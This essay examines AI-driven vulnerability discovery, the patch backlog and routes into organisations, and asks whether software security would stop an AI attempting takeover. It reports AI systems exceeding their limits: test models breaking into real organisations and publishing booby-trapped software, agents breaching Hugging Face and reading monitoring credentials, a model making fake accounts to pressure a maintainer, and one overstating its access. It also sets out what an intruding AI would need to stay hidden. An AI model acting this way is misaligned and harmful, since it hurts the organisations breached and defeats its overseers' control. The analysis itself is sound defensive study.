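Against a browser or a popular operating system, continually finding new flaws is usually more useful than keeping a stockpile. Keeping exploits ready used to make sense because, after finding a flaw, BUSBY's developers needed a median of 22 days to turn it into a working exploit. Models are removing much of this delay, and they can also work from flaws that defenders have already found. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits, for about $1,000 each, from Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet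 reached users' browsers.

To maintain 69 zero-days with a mean life of six months, an AI has to find 138 a year, or one every two to three days. An AI that can do that could start with no stockpile and probably find a zero-day within a week. It would need all 69 only if it had to attack many systems at once or was about to lose its computers.

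## Comparing the pace of repair with the pace of discovery

An AI that finds a zero-day can use it as soon as it has a working exploit. A defender who finds the same flaw still has to get it repaired on every computer that runs the program, and most of those computers belong to other people. If AI speeds up discovery much more than repair, the main result could be a long list of known but unrepaired flaws.

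### From discovery to a safe computer

Suppose volunteers maintain the badge printer's software, and a company's AI finds the missing length check. Several things have to happen before any particular printer is safe:

| Step | What AI can do | What still waits for people |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the flaw | Reproduce most memory errors | Judging other kinds of flaws, and how serious each one is |
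| Report it | Write the report | The volunteers have to read it |
| Write a patch | Draft the change | Checking that the change removes the flaw and breaks nothing |
| Release the patch | Run tests | Deciding when to publish, and telling the makers of products that contain the program |
| Install it | Very little on most systems | The owner has to hear of the patch, test it and find a time to restart the machine |

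The flaw stops being a zero-day once the volunteers read the report, but the printers are as vulnerable as before.

In May, Anthropic described the bottleneck as people's capacity to check flaws, report them, and design and deploy patches. Its dashboard for 2 November is consistent with this. By then, Anthropic had reported 5,087 of Claude's findings to maintainers, including 3,225 that no outside firm had checked. Maintainers had replied to 3,635 and patched 629. The dashboard doesn't include installations of patches, which are hard to measure for open-source software.

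Finders usually give maintainers a fixed time to repair a flaw before publishing the details. The deadline pressures slow maintainers, but if it passes without a patch, attackers learn about a flaw they can still exploit. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this time from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws reported from January 2027, and to 45 for the rest. Anthropic argues that models can now help write fixes, and that when one model finds a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. If that is right, keeping a flaw quiet for 90 days protects fewer people than it used to. But Anthropic acknowledges that flaws in critical infrastructure or in a published standard can take longer to fix, as the Wi-Fi flaw behind KRACK would have.

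### A hundred thousand flaws

Public databases give each recorded vulnerability a number called a CVE. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November. Another count reached 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Loupia's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) reports that VulnCheck believes researchers found most of the new ones with AI's help.

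A CVE records when somebody reported a flaw, and many of these flaws had been there for years, so the doubling doesn't mean that software has become half as secure. We also can't tell from the total how many of the flaws have a patch, or how many remain to be found.

VulnCheck puts the share of flaws that attackers exploit at a steady 1.4%. With twice as many flaws, that share amounts to about 1,400 exploited flaws instead of 670. The figure counts only exploitation that somebody noticed, and attackers have had little time to exploit a flaw recorded in November.

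Other organisations count far fewer exploited flaws. Google found 141 that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August, about 0.2% of the flaws recorded in that time. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) reports 324 additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws by 27 November, a 45% increase on 2025. These organisations define exploitation differently, so the direction of the change is more reliable than any of the totals.

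On 13 October, Microsoft released fixes for more than 1,400 vulnerabilities, exceeding its previous record of 1,261 for a whole year. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs, 2026) reports that September's total of nearly 1,000 was about ten times that of a normal month. Microsoft credits language models for the volume of discoveries. At least 78 of October's flaws were critical, and attackers were already using one.

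So a rich company that controls its own code can repair flaws very quickly. But 1,400 fixes could be nearly all of Microsoft's old flaws or only a small share of them, and the count doesn't include how many customers installed the update.

### Is it 4% or 12%?

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is a hostile review of Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gives defenders access to its models. It draws on Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that the company has reported or plans to report. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives the breakdown. Excluding duplicates and withdrawn entries, 217 flaws had been fixed, 4,866 had been reported to maintainers without a recorded fix, and 193 had not yet been reported. About 4% of the 5,083 reported flaws had therefore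 been fixed.

Maintainers have released fixes for 629 of the flaws Anthropic reported, or 12%. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) found that this count, from the dashboard, includes every reported flaw with a released fix, while the ledger's count of 217 includes only flaws marked there as fixed. The ledger seems to lag behind the actual fixes. VulnCheck emphasizes that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and November, but the dashboard's count rose by 208 over roughly the same period, from 421 in September (Garrity, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). The lower figure therefore mostly reflects Anthropic's bookkeeping, and 12% is the better estimate.

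VulnCheck also misreads the rise in duplicates from 2 to 1,670. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, but VulnCheck takes duplicates as a sign that other people found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting.

The review's claims about the burden on maintainers are better supported. Curl's maintainers had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner and rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities. If the same share of all 3,225 unchecked reports were false, about 2,450 of them would need no patch, and the 629 patches would be about 24% of the remaining reports. Curl has unusually few flaws, so the share of false reports across all the unchecked reports is probably lower. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws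 only in public, where attackers can read them too. It changed its rules because of the number of reports it was getting from everyone, not just Anthropic.

Better reports may get faster repairs. KIberblick runs a small scanning service that checks each finding before reporting it, and says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. It has an obvious interest in making its service look good, and maintainers can handle 120 reports across 15 projects much more easily than thousands.

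Neither percentage includes the flaws that Anthropic's partners find and fix in their own software. VulnCheck also reports that attackers have exploited only 2 of the 442 CVEs it credits to Anthropic. This could be because the flaws are of little use to attackers, or because defenders repaired the useful ones in time.

### Attacks that start from a patch

Attackers can also learn from a patch by comparing the old and new versions of the program to see what changed and work out what was wrong. A flaw with a public patch, like the one WannaCry used, is called an *n-day*.

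Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 flaws in January to 10,740 in August, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. Attackers exploited 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, puts the growth in exploitation at almost 100%, probably by comparing the same months of each year.

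Google attributes the growth mainly to attackers quickly building exploits for high-risk flaws, "rather than a flood of new zero-days". Its researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare software versions and read patches because this is easier than finding new flaws. This would be difficult to confirm from outside, since an exploit written with AI may look the same as one written without it.

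A discovery by defenders can help attackers. For example, in February BeyondTrust disclosed a serious flaw in its software that a security firm's AI agent had found. Within four days Google saw one group of attackers using the flaw, and within a week five more. Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, adds that flaws found by AI are more likely than others to let an attacker run programs on a remote machine, so their patches are often the ones that matter most.

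Owners are usually slower than this. The security firm Rapid7 found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on the US government's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to 5 in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure*. The credit-rating company Moody's found that organisations typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers are already exploiting. A capable AI could therefore do a lot of damage without any zero-days, by reading each patch on the day it comes out and attacking systems that haven't installed it.

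### When patches break things

Owners have reasons to wait before installing patches. A patch changes a working system and may conflict with other software that the patch's author has never seen.

Suppose each fix has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking something important at a particular company, independently of the others. With 100 fixes a month, the chance of at least one breakage is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%. With 1,400 fixes it is about 75%. The company would have far more outages even if the fixes were as good as ever, and more still if it tested each one less carefully to keep up.

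In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the NSA within about a week. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) cites press reports suggesting that the rush to patch caused them. Nobody has publicly established this for all five, and large organisations had outages before AI started finding flaws. But the explanation is plausible, and if system owners believe it, some will go back to patching slowly.

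Patching quickly and carefully takes a lot of people. Hendrix and Faler mention that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. A small water company can't bring in that many people.

### How a backlog grows

According to the dashboard, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May, and maintainers had patched 97 of them. By 2 November, the totals were 5,087 reported and 629 patched. That's about 650 reports and 100 patches a month, and the number of reported but unpatched flaws grew from 1,499 to 4,458.

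If flaws arrive at a constant rate r and maintainers repair them at a constant rate p, a backlog that starts at B₀ will be, after t months,

B = B₀ + (r − p) × t.

With r = 650 and p = 100, the backlog of 4,458 would grow to about 11,000 in a year. If maintainers worked seven times as fast and repaired 700 a month, they would gain only 50 a month and need more than seven years to clear it. At 1,300 a month, they would need seven months. So getting repairs just ahead of discovery achieves very little, while getting them to twice the rate of discovery solves the problem quickly. (These rates are rough, partly because some reports are false and Anthropic stopped counting duplicates before the November update.)

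Constant discovery is a poor assumption in the long run, because it would mean the flaws never run out. Suppose instead that a body of software starts with 10,000 flaws that current models could find. Each month, defenders find 10% of those still hidden, and maintainers repair 300. The result depends on how many new flaws programmers add:

| Case | Backlog after 1 year | After 3 years | Eventually |
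|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders always find 1,000 a month | 8,400 | 25,200 | Grows forever |
| Flaws run out, with no new ones | 3,600 | 0 | Stays at 0 |
| New code adds 200 a month | 4,500 | 4,200 | Clears after nearly 7 years |
| New code adds 400 a month | 5,500 | 9,500 | Grows forever |

If programmers add no new flaws, defenders find 1,000 in the first month but fewer than 300 in the thirteenth. Maintainers then catch up and clear the backlog in under three years. If new code adds 200 flaws a month, the rate of discovery eventually settles at 200 a month, which maintainers can handle. If it adds 400 a month, maintainers can't keep up, however thoroughly anyone cleans up the old code.

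Clearing the backlog doesn't get rid of every flaw, either. If 200 new flaws appear each month and a search finds 10% of the hidden ones, the number still hidden settles at 2,000, because 10% of 2,000 is 200. An attacker with a similar model could look for these too. Finding 20% a month would halve the number to 1,000, and so would halving the number of new flaws. Reducing new flaws is probably better, because a flaw that a programmer removes before release needs no report, patch or installation.

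Practitioners disagree about whether repair will keep pace with discovery. In November Linus Torvalds, who leads the development of Linux, saw signs that the surge in AI-prompted patches had peaked. That month Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, warned of a "vulnerability tsunami" within months that would leave too little time to patch critical infrastructure. Both could be right, because Linux has many skilled maintainers and much of the software in power stations and hospitals does not.

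### What repairing everything might cost

An essay on an online forum estimates the cost of finding and fixing most vulnerabilities in open-source software, especially the programs the internet depends on. Its median estimate is $1.9 billion, with a 90% interval from $31 million to $168 billion, a more than 5,000-fold range. The mean is about $140 billion because a few extremely expensive possibilities dominate the average.

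The range is wide because the inputs are weak. An AI wrote the calculation and the essay's author adjusted it. The price of the model is one of the weakest inputs. The essay quotes the price of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap older model from Google, and notes that a model able to do the job would cost more, though how much more is unknown. The calculation also leaves out the cost of setting up the project, testing the patches, having people supervise and review the work, and finding flaws that arise only when several programs interact. According to Anthropic's evidence, review is the slowest part.

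A shortage of qualified reviewers may slow repair more than their wages do. If each of 100,000 flaws needed ten hours from a reviewer at $100 an hour, the total would be $100 million, which is small next to the median. But only a handful of people know a given program well enough to approve a change to it, and money can't produce more of them by next month.

The estimate doesn't include installation, which each owner pays for separately. If Bank of America's 1,000 contractors cost $200,000 a year each, the bank would spend $200 million a year, several times the low estimate for repairing open-source software for everyone.

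Someone also has to be willing to pay, and each user of an open-source program would prefer that someone else did, since everyone who uses it benefits when it gets safer. The essay points out that Google once made news by giving $600,000 for fuzzing open-source software, and that an EU programme for such software spent roughly €340 million over about eight years. AI companies have since paid for a great deal of searching for vulnerabilities, but for much less of the maintainers' time.

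### Who gains from better AI?

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments from earlier writers that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. He asked how AI might change each, and concluded that the subject has too many sides for a single answer.

Two of the arguments seem to contradict each other but apply to different situations. The argument that attackers need only one success applies to an attacker who would accept any target, while the argument that attackers must penetrate all defences applies to one who has to get into a particular company and can fail at any layer.

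Several other considerations are about repair. Attackers have an advantage because defence requires reliability and involves more bureaucracy. An attacker can retry an exploit that crashes, but a bank whose patch crashes gets news coverage. Defenders have the advantage of choosing what software to run and how to connect it, and they can watch their own networks. They can also recover, for instance from backups, so a successful break-in may not achieve much.

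AI could reduce the attackers' advantage in reliability by testing patches faster and more thoroughly. It is less likely to reduce bureaucratic delays much, because a hospital's managers still have to agree on when to take the records system offline. They may eventually let an AI decide, but that would give attackers another system to try to subvert.

The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer makes a different case for defence in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021). He argues that hackers have to trade off speed, the intensity of the effect and control over it. An attacker in a hurry tends to do less damage or lose control of the effect, and one who wants a large, precise effect has to study the target for a long time, during which defenders may notice. His evidence comes from human teams, mainly in Russian operations against Ukraine. An AI that can study a network in an hour would weaken the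 argument about speed, but it would still have to stay hidden, and it couldn't practise on a power station it has never seen. The trade-off also gives little protection to targets from which an attacker only wants to steal computing power, because precision hardly matters there.

The economist Robin Hanson, by contrast, forecasts widespread hacking. The figures for 2026 so far partly support his forecast. Exploitation has clearly risen, but much less than the ability to find flaws. This could be because most criminals already had more flaws than they could use, so making flaws easier to find wouldn't help them much. Exploitation could also be lagging, since the first open-weight model that could build complete exploits appeared only in August.

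Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, replied in 2025 to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone. His main objection is that the AI's abilities grow enormously in the scenario while everyone else's defences barely improve. He argues that other people would also be using AI that good, including to secure their software, and he expects computer security to strongly favour the defender in the end.

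This objection to the scenario seems right. If the attacker's AI can find every flaw in a program, a similar AI could have found them before the program was released, or written a version with a proof. But the argument assumes that defenders have a comparable AI, use it, and have time to install the resulting software. The figures on patching make it doubtful that they will have enough time in the next few years.

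### Between now and the final state

Software could eventually become secure even if the transition is dangerous. Writing for Google in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) expects that code will eventually be "more difficult to exploit than ever", but also expects a critical window of risk while defenders harden the software people already use. Buterin's argument is mainly about the final state, so a wave of hacking before then wouldn't refute it.

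The transition to more secure software matters more than it may seem when judging whether software security would stop an AI. An AI that tries to take over in 2027 will face the software people have installed by then. The state that the transition leads to may also never settle, as when programmers keep adding flaws.

Early access programmes give defenders a strong model before attackers have one, to try to make the transition less dangerous. Anthropic started with twelve large partners in April, and the Cloud Security Alliance reports that Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that the company merged its programmes into three levels of access in October.

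A head start is useful only if the repair is finished before it ends. For a flaw that Anthropic reported to an open-source project on 7 April, the day it announced the programme, maintainers who used the full 90 days released the patch on 6 July. An owner who took the typical three months installed it in early October, six months after the report. The head start had ended more than a month earlier, after about four months, when GLM-5.3 became available. Anyone could have used that model to read the patch and attack unpatched systems.

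Repair keeps up with discovery much better when an organisation finds the flaws, fixes them and installs the fixes itself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports on repairs inside the company's own systems, which number nearly 30 times the patches in its open-source programme. An "issue" may be much smaller than a vulnerability, so the two counts aren't really comparable, but Anthropic didn't have to wait for volunteer maintainers to respond. Browser makers are in a similar position because browsers update themselves, usually within days.

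Early access therefore most helps the companies that were already best at security and the users whose machines they can update directly. It helps much less when someone runs an old server that includes a dozen open-source libraries and may not know which ones. That owner would benefit more from automatic updates, or from disconnecting the server from the internet, than from a longer head start.

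## Counting the routes into an organisation

Suppose a clinic keeps its patients' records in a program with a complete proof that it shows a record only to accounts with permission to see it. A nurse types her password into a fake login page, and a thief uses it to log in as her. The program shows the thief the records because her account has permission to see them, so the proof still holds.

The thief could also avoid the program altogether, because the proof closes only one route to the records and the thief needs only one other. Every night the clinic copies the database to a backup server that somebody set up years ago. A billing company receives some of the records, and the help desk will reset anyone's password over the phone.

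### Break-ins that need no zero-day

Attackers have at least five ways into an organisation that don't depend on an unknown flaw:

- They use stolen credentials, such as a password or a digital key, to log in as a legitimate user.
- They deceive staff. *Phishing* uses a fake message or phone call to get a password or make someone run a program. *Pretexting* is a more patient version in which the attacker invents a story and builds up trust.
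- They find wrong settings, such as a private file that anyone can read or an account with more permissions than it needs.
- They exploit a known flaw in an old device that nobody has patched.
- They compromise a supplier whose software or staff the organisation already trusts.

Two large collections of cases show roughly how often each route is used. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries, with data from almost a hundred contributors. *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition*, from Google's investigation firm Mandiant, covers the break-ins the firm worked on in 2025. Some of the smaller shares come from SecurityWeek.

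| How the break-in began | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 31% | 32% |
| Phishing | 16% | 11% by voice, 6% by email |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% |
| Pretexting | 6% | not listed |
| An earlier break-in by someone else | not listed | 10% |

In Verizon's data, 35% of breaches began with stolen credentials or deception, and 31% began with software flaws. That 31% includes known flaws with a patch, so the share for zero-days is smaller.

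Software flaws are becoming more important, though. Their share in Verizon's data rose from 20% to 31% in a year, making them the most common route in for the first time in the report's 19 years. Security Point Break (2026) notes that some of the fall in stolen credentials is due to Verizon now counting pretexting separately. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the incidents happened between November 2024 and October 2025, before models like Mythos Preview, so the share of software flaws may well be higher now.

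Counting only how a break-in began also leaves out much of what happens afterwards. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* reports that attackers abused credentials at some point in 39% of breaches, three times the share that began with credential abuse. Intruders who gained extra permissions did so without exploiting a vulnerability in 83% of cases. The Center has a reason to emphasise this because it publishes recommended security settings, but the figures are Verizon's.

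Wrong settings can go uncorrected for months. Verizon found that it took almost eight months to correct half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions in suppliers' cloud accounts. Experts make these mistakes too. The AI Security Institute spent two weeks using AI models to look for wrong settings in a test version of its own research platform, and found one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

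Intruders use old devices to hide as well as to get in. Mandiant describes intruders who hide in routers and similar equipment at the edge of a network, where ordinary security software doesn't run. In cases involving one hidden program, they stayed an average of 393 days.

Suppliers played some part in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's data, up from about 30% a year earlier. The share was 61% in manufacturing and 32% in healthcare. (These cases overlap with the others, since an attacker may reach a supplier by stealing a password.)

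An AI may also receive valuable information without breaking in. Verizon found that 45% of employees regularly use AI on work devices, and that 67% of users do so through accounts their employer doesn't control. When staff sent company data to AI services against the rules, they most often sent source code, which would help an attacker find flaws.

All these shares describe what human attackers chose to do. If software had no flaws, the attackers behind that 31% would try something else, and some would succeed.

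### Koppel and his critic on layers

The usual reply is that getting in isn't enough. In the 2022 discussion, Koppel objected to the assumption that an attacker who takes over one program can take over the whole machine or network. He thought that was still sometimes true, but less and less often, because of *layered defence*, or several barriers between an intruder and anything important. His example was SELinux, an addition to Linux that can restrict even *root*, the account that normally controls the whole machine.

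The critic with long security experience replied that people use the term for two different things. Some barriers only slow an intruder down, because the intruder has to look around and plan again after each one. That works if the intruder needs as much time as a human would. Other barriers are supposed to stop the intruder completely, and a flaw in one should leave the next intact. This requires that the barriers not share a mechanism, but he thought they often did. For example, SELinux is part of the Linux kernel, so a single kernel flaw can defeat both it and the ordinary permissions.

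He added that an attacker may not need root, since someone who wants the data in a database can take over only the database program. Many administrators also turn SELinux off because it is inconvenient. In his experience, skilled testers with reasonable time and no artificial restrictions almost always reached their objective.

Mandiant's cases support his point about shared mechanisms. Many organisations use a single login system for their office computers, servers and backups, so an intruder who controls it can reach all three. Many also run dozens of virtual computers on one physical machine, using a program called a *hypervisor*. An intruder who controls the hypervisor can copy a virtual computer's disk, bypassing the defences inside that computer.

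But layered defences can work. The kernel in DARPA's helicopter kept attackers in the camera's partition, and Firefox's locked objects blocked Mythos Preview's attempts to escape the sandbox. Developments Today's *OpenAI says TanStack attack reached two employee devices* describes how attackers compromised a piece of open-source software that many companies use, and through it reached two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI reported no evidence that they reached customer data or the production systems that run its services. This is the company's own account of its defences, but it is the outcome Koppel would predict.

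So both were right about different organisations. The number of layers is a poor guide to an organisation's security. It is more useful to ask, for each pair of layers, what single failure would open both. At the clinic, an administrator's stolen password might open the records program, the backup server and the log that should have recorded the theft.

The critic's argument about delay is harder to answer. Suppose an attack has ten steps, each of which takes a human team a day and an AI ten minutes. The defenders have ten days to notice the human team but only 1 hour and 40 minutes to notice the AI, perhaps while they are asleep.

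Defenders could respond automatically. The critic doubted this would help, because a defence as clever and fast as the attacking AI would have to be a similar AI, and wouldn't exist until after people needed it. This has gone better than he expected. For example, Hugging Face's own AI agents helped stop the OpenAI model that broke in.

### Fifty routes with a 2% chance each

The effect of secure software on a whole organisation depends on what else is open. Suppose an organisation has 50 independent routes, and each has a 2% chance of working for a particular attacker. The chance that none works is 0.98^50, or 36%, so the chance that at least one works is

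1 − 0.98^50 = 64%.

Now suppose that 30 of the routes depend on software flaws, and that proofs and patches remove them all. The chance that at least one of the other 20 works is

1 − 0.98^20 = 33%.

That would be an enormous achievement, and it would roughly halve the risk. To get below 5%, the owner would also have to cut the chance for each remaining route from 2% to about 0.26%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has a list of all the routes into a real organisation, but similar numbers give the same pattern.

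A route that works 2% of the time usually consists of several steps that are each much more likely to succeed. An attacker might have a 40% chance of stealing a password, a 25% chance of getting past a second login check and a 20% chance of getting from that account to the payroll server. Multiplying these gives 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 2%.

If a better login check reduced the 25% to 5%, the whole route would have a 0.4% chance of working. If all 20 remaining routes went through a check like this, the chance that at least one worked would fall from 33% to about 8%. Improving one step that every route needs can therefore reduce the risk more than eliminating every software flaw.

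**Shared barriers and shared weaknesses.** This still assumes that the attacker has a fresh 5% chance at the login check on each route. It may be more realistic to assume a 5% chance that the check has a mistake that lets an attacker through every time. Then the attacker's overall chance can't exceed 5%, however many routes lead to the check. Such a check would be close to a bottleneck, provided that every route goes through it.

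A shared weakness, by contrast, raises the overall chance of a break-in. If there is a 10% chance that the attacker can take over the login system, and doing so opens everything, the overall chance is at least 10%. The 20 other routes, at 2% each, give a 33% chance that at least one works, so the total is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.33, or about 40%.

**Detection.** So far the attacker has been able to try every route. Suppose instead that it tries them one at a time, and that after each failure there is a chance d that the defenders notice and shut it out for good. To succeed on a particular route, it must have failed on all the earlier ones without being shut out. The chance of failing once and still being able to continue is

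r = 0.98 × (1 − d).

The chance of success on route number k is therefore 0.02 × r^(k−1). Adding these up for n routes gives 0.02 × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r):

| Chance that a failure ends the attack | 50 routes | 20 routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 33% |
| 1% | 52% | 30% |
| 10% | 17% | 16% |

When detection is good, removing the 30 software routes hardly matters, because the attacker rarely gets to try more than a few routes. Detection helps much less if the attacker can come back, and the critic expected that it usually could. If the attacker can return after every detection, its chance of getting in is again 64% or 33%.

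An attacker that doesn't mind which organisation it gets into is also hard to stop. If it has a 33% chance of getting into each of ten similar organisations, its chance of getting into at least one is 98%. Even at 16% each, that chance is about 82%.

### What AI has done on simulated networks

The AI Security Institute tests whether models can carry out a complete attack by giving them a simulated network to take over. One simulation, called The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company and has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. In December, the institute reported on Zero Energy, its hardest simulation so far.

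| Simulation | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 runs |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | The best model finished 6 of 10 runs |
| Cooling Tower | April 2026 | Mythos Preview didn't finish |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | The best model finished 3 of 10 runs |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra finished 12 of 12 runs |

The April results are in the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, and the May results are in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The network had no active defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so d was 0.

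Zero Energy is a better test of layered defence. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that it has stronger security controls and that its designers didn't deliberately leave a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model from the same company, never got through, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra found their own routes through in every completed run.

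Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. At that price, $1 million would buy 20,000 attempts. But a setup error gave the model a head start, the institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, and again no security team was watching. The result is strong evidence for the critic's view that static barriers only delay an attacker, and that an AI needs little time to get past them. The run didn't test detection, which made the largest difference in the calculation above. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

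Two trends suggest that results like this will soon be ordinary. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, also by the AI Security Institute, estimated in February that the length of the security tasks models can complete alone was doubling every 4.7 months, down from an estimate of 8 months the previous November. The next models performed well above what either estimate predicted. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that each tenfold increase in computing per attempt added roughly the same amount of progress, with no sign of levelling off.

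### What AI has done in real organisations

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) reported growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in real attacks. The best-known case was an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had used Claude against about thirty organisations and got into a small number of them. TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* calls it the first documented state-sponsored attack carried out by AI.

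People still chose the targets and checked the results. Futurism's *You're a Red Teamer, Claude* quotes Anthropic's Jacob Klein saying the model exaggerated its access and sometimes reported that it had got into a system when it hadn't, so the attackers had to review its work. An AI attacking alone would have had to catch those errors itself. The model was from 2025, and the complete runs on Zero Energy suggest the problem is now much smaller.

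In 2026, models got into real organisations with nobody directing them to. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what the company found when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. Its models were supposed to attack fictional targets on a closed network, but because of a mistake in the setup they could reach the internet. They got into three real organisations:

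- One lost credentials, and the model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- Another was a security company that ran booby-trapped software the model had published. The software ran on 15 real systems before the site hosting it removed it automatically, after about an hour.
- The third had an application with well-known kinds of weakness. The model found it after scanning about 9,000 targets, and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

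The models got in through weak passwords, among other things, and used no complex vulnerabilities. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, that its first search had missed.

The attack on Hugging Face was much more sophisticated. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took complete control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets. Some were credentials for the tool OpenAI used to watch for intruders, which shows how layers can fail together.

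A model has also put pressure on a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions after the AI Security Institute deliberately gave it internet access. The institute later said these included making fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project, and that no harm resulted.

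Ross McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, argues that the security fundamentals of the past three decades still decide the outcome. Anthropic's cases fit that view very well, because better passwords and someone watching the logs would probably have stopped most of them. The Hugging Face attack fits it less well, because it also used zero-days. All these models were pursuing a test objective and made little effort to hide, so the cases don't show how a model would do if it tried to stay unnoticed for months.

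### What an intruder still lacks

An AI that gets into an organisation has access to some computers, some data and perhaps some accounts. A plan to gain power also needs other things, and lacking any one of them can limit the plan.

**Computing power.** Suppose one copy of the AI needs 800 gigabytes of fast memory. An office laptop has perhaps 16, so the AI would need 50 laptops to run a single copy. They would have to exchange data constantly over ordinary network connections, so the copy would run very slowly. Machines that can run a large model properly are mostly in data centres. The owners pay for the electricity and rent out the time, so they have good reason to notice when somebody else is using the machines. An AI that needs this hardware can't get it by breaking into the weakest of a million office networks.

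**Money.** Ransom is one way to turn access into money, but 69% of the ransomware victims in Verizon's data didn't pay, and the median payment was $139,875. If that were also the average payment, an attacker would make about $43,000 per victim, including those who don't pay, and would need about 23,000 victims to make $1 billion, more than all the breaches in the data. (The average is probably higher, because a few victims pay a great deal.) Demanding a ransom also reveals the break-in. The Claude model that published the booby-trapped software couldn't raise even the money for a phone number, though it tried several ways, and found a free way round the problem. But an AI can also earn money by doing useful work online, and secure software doesn't prevent that.

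**Physical effects.** A model that finishes Cooling Tower can interfere with a simulated plant. Real plants differ from one another, and some keep their safety systems off outside networks. Damaging a factory is also much easier than making it build something new. An intruder might stop production by changing a few settings, but a new product would require materials, maintenance and workers who follow the intruder's instructions. The intruder could hire or deceive people to provide these, but that takes time and they might become suspicious.

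**Continued control.** Owners who discover an intruder can change passwords, reinstall machines and restore backups. In Mandiant's cases, the median time from break-in to discovery was 14 days, and 52% of the organisations noticed signs of the intrusion themselves. In cases involving espionage or North Korean workers hired under false identities, the median was 122 days.

Suppose an AI gets into 1,000 organisations on the same day, and owners discover it at a constant rate. If the median time to discovery is 14 days, it would still be undetected in about 12 organisations after 90 days; if the median is 122 days, it would be undetected in about 600. Real discovery would be less regular, and Mandiant can only count intruders that somebody eventually found. But an AI that needs to hold many systems for months has to be as stealthy as the best human spies in nearly all of them, since one careful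 owner who finds it can warn the rest.

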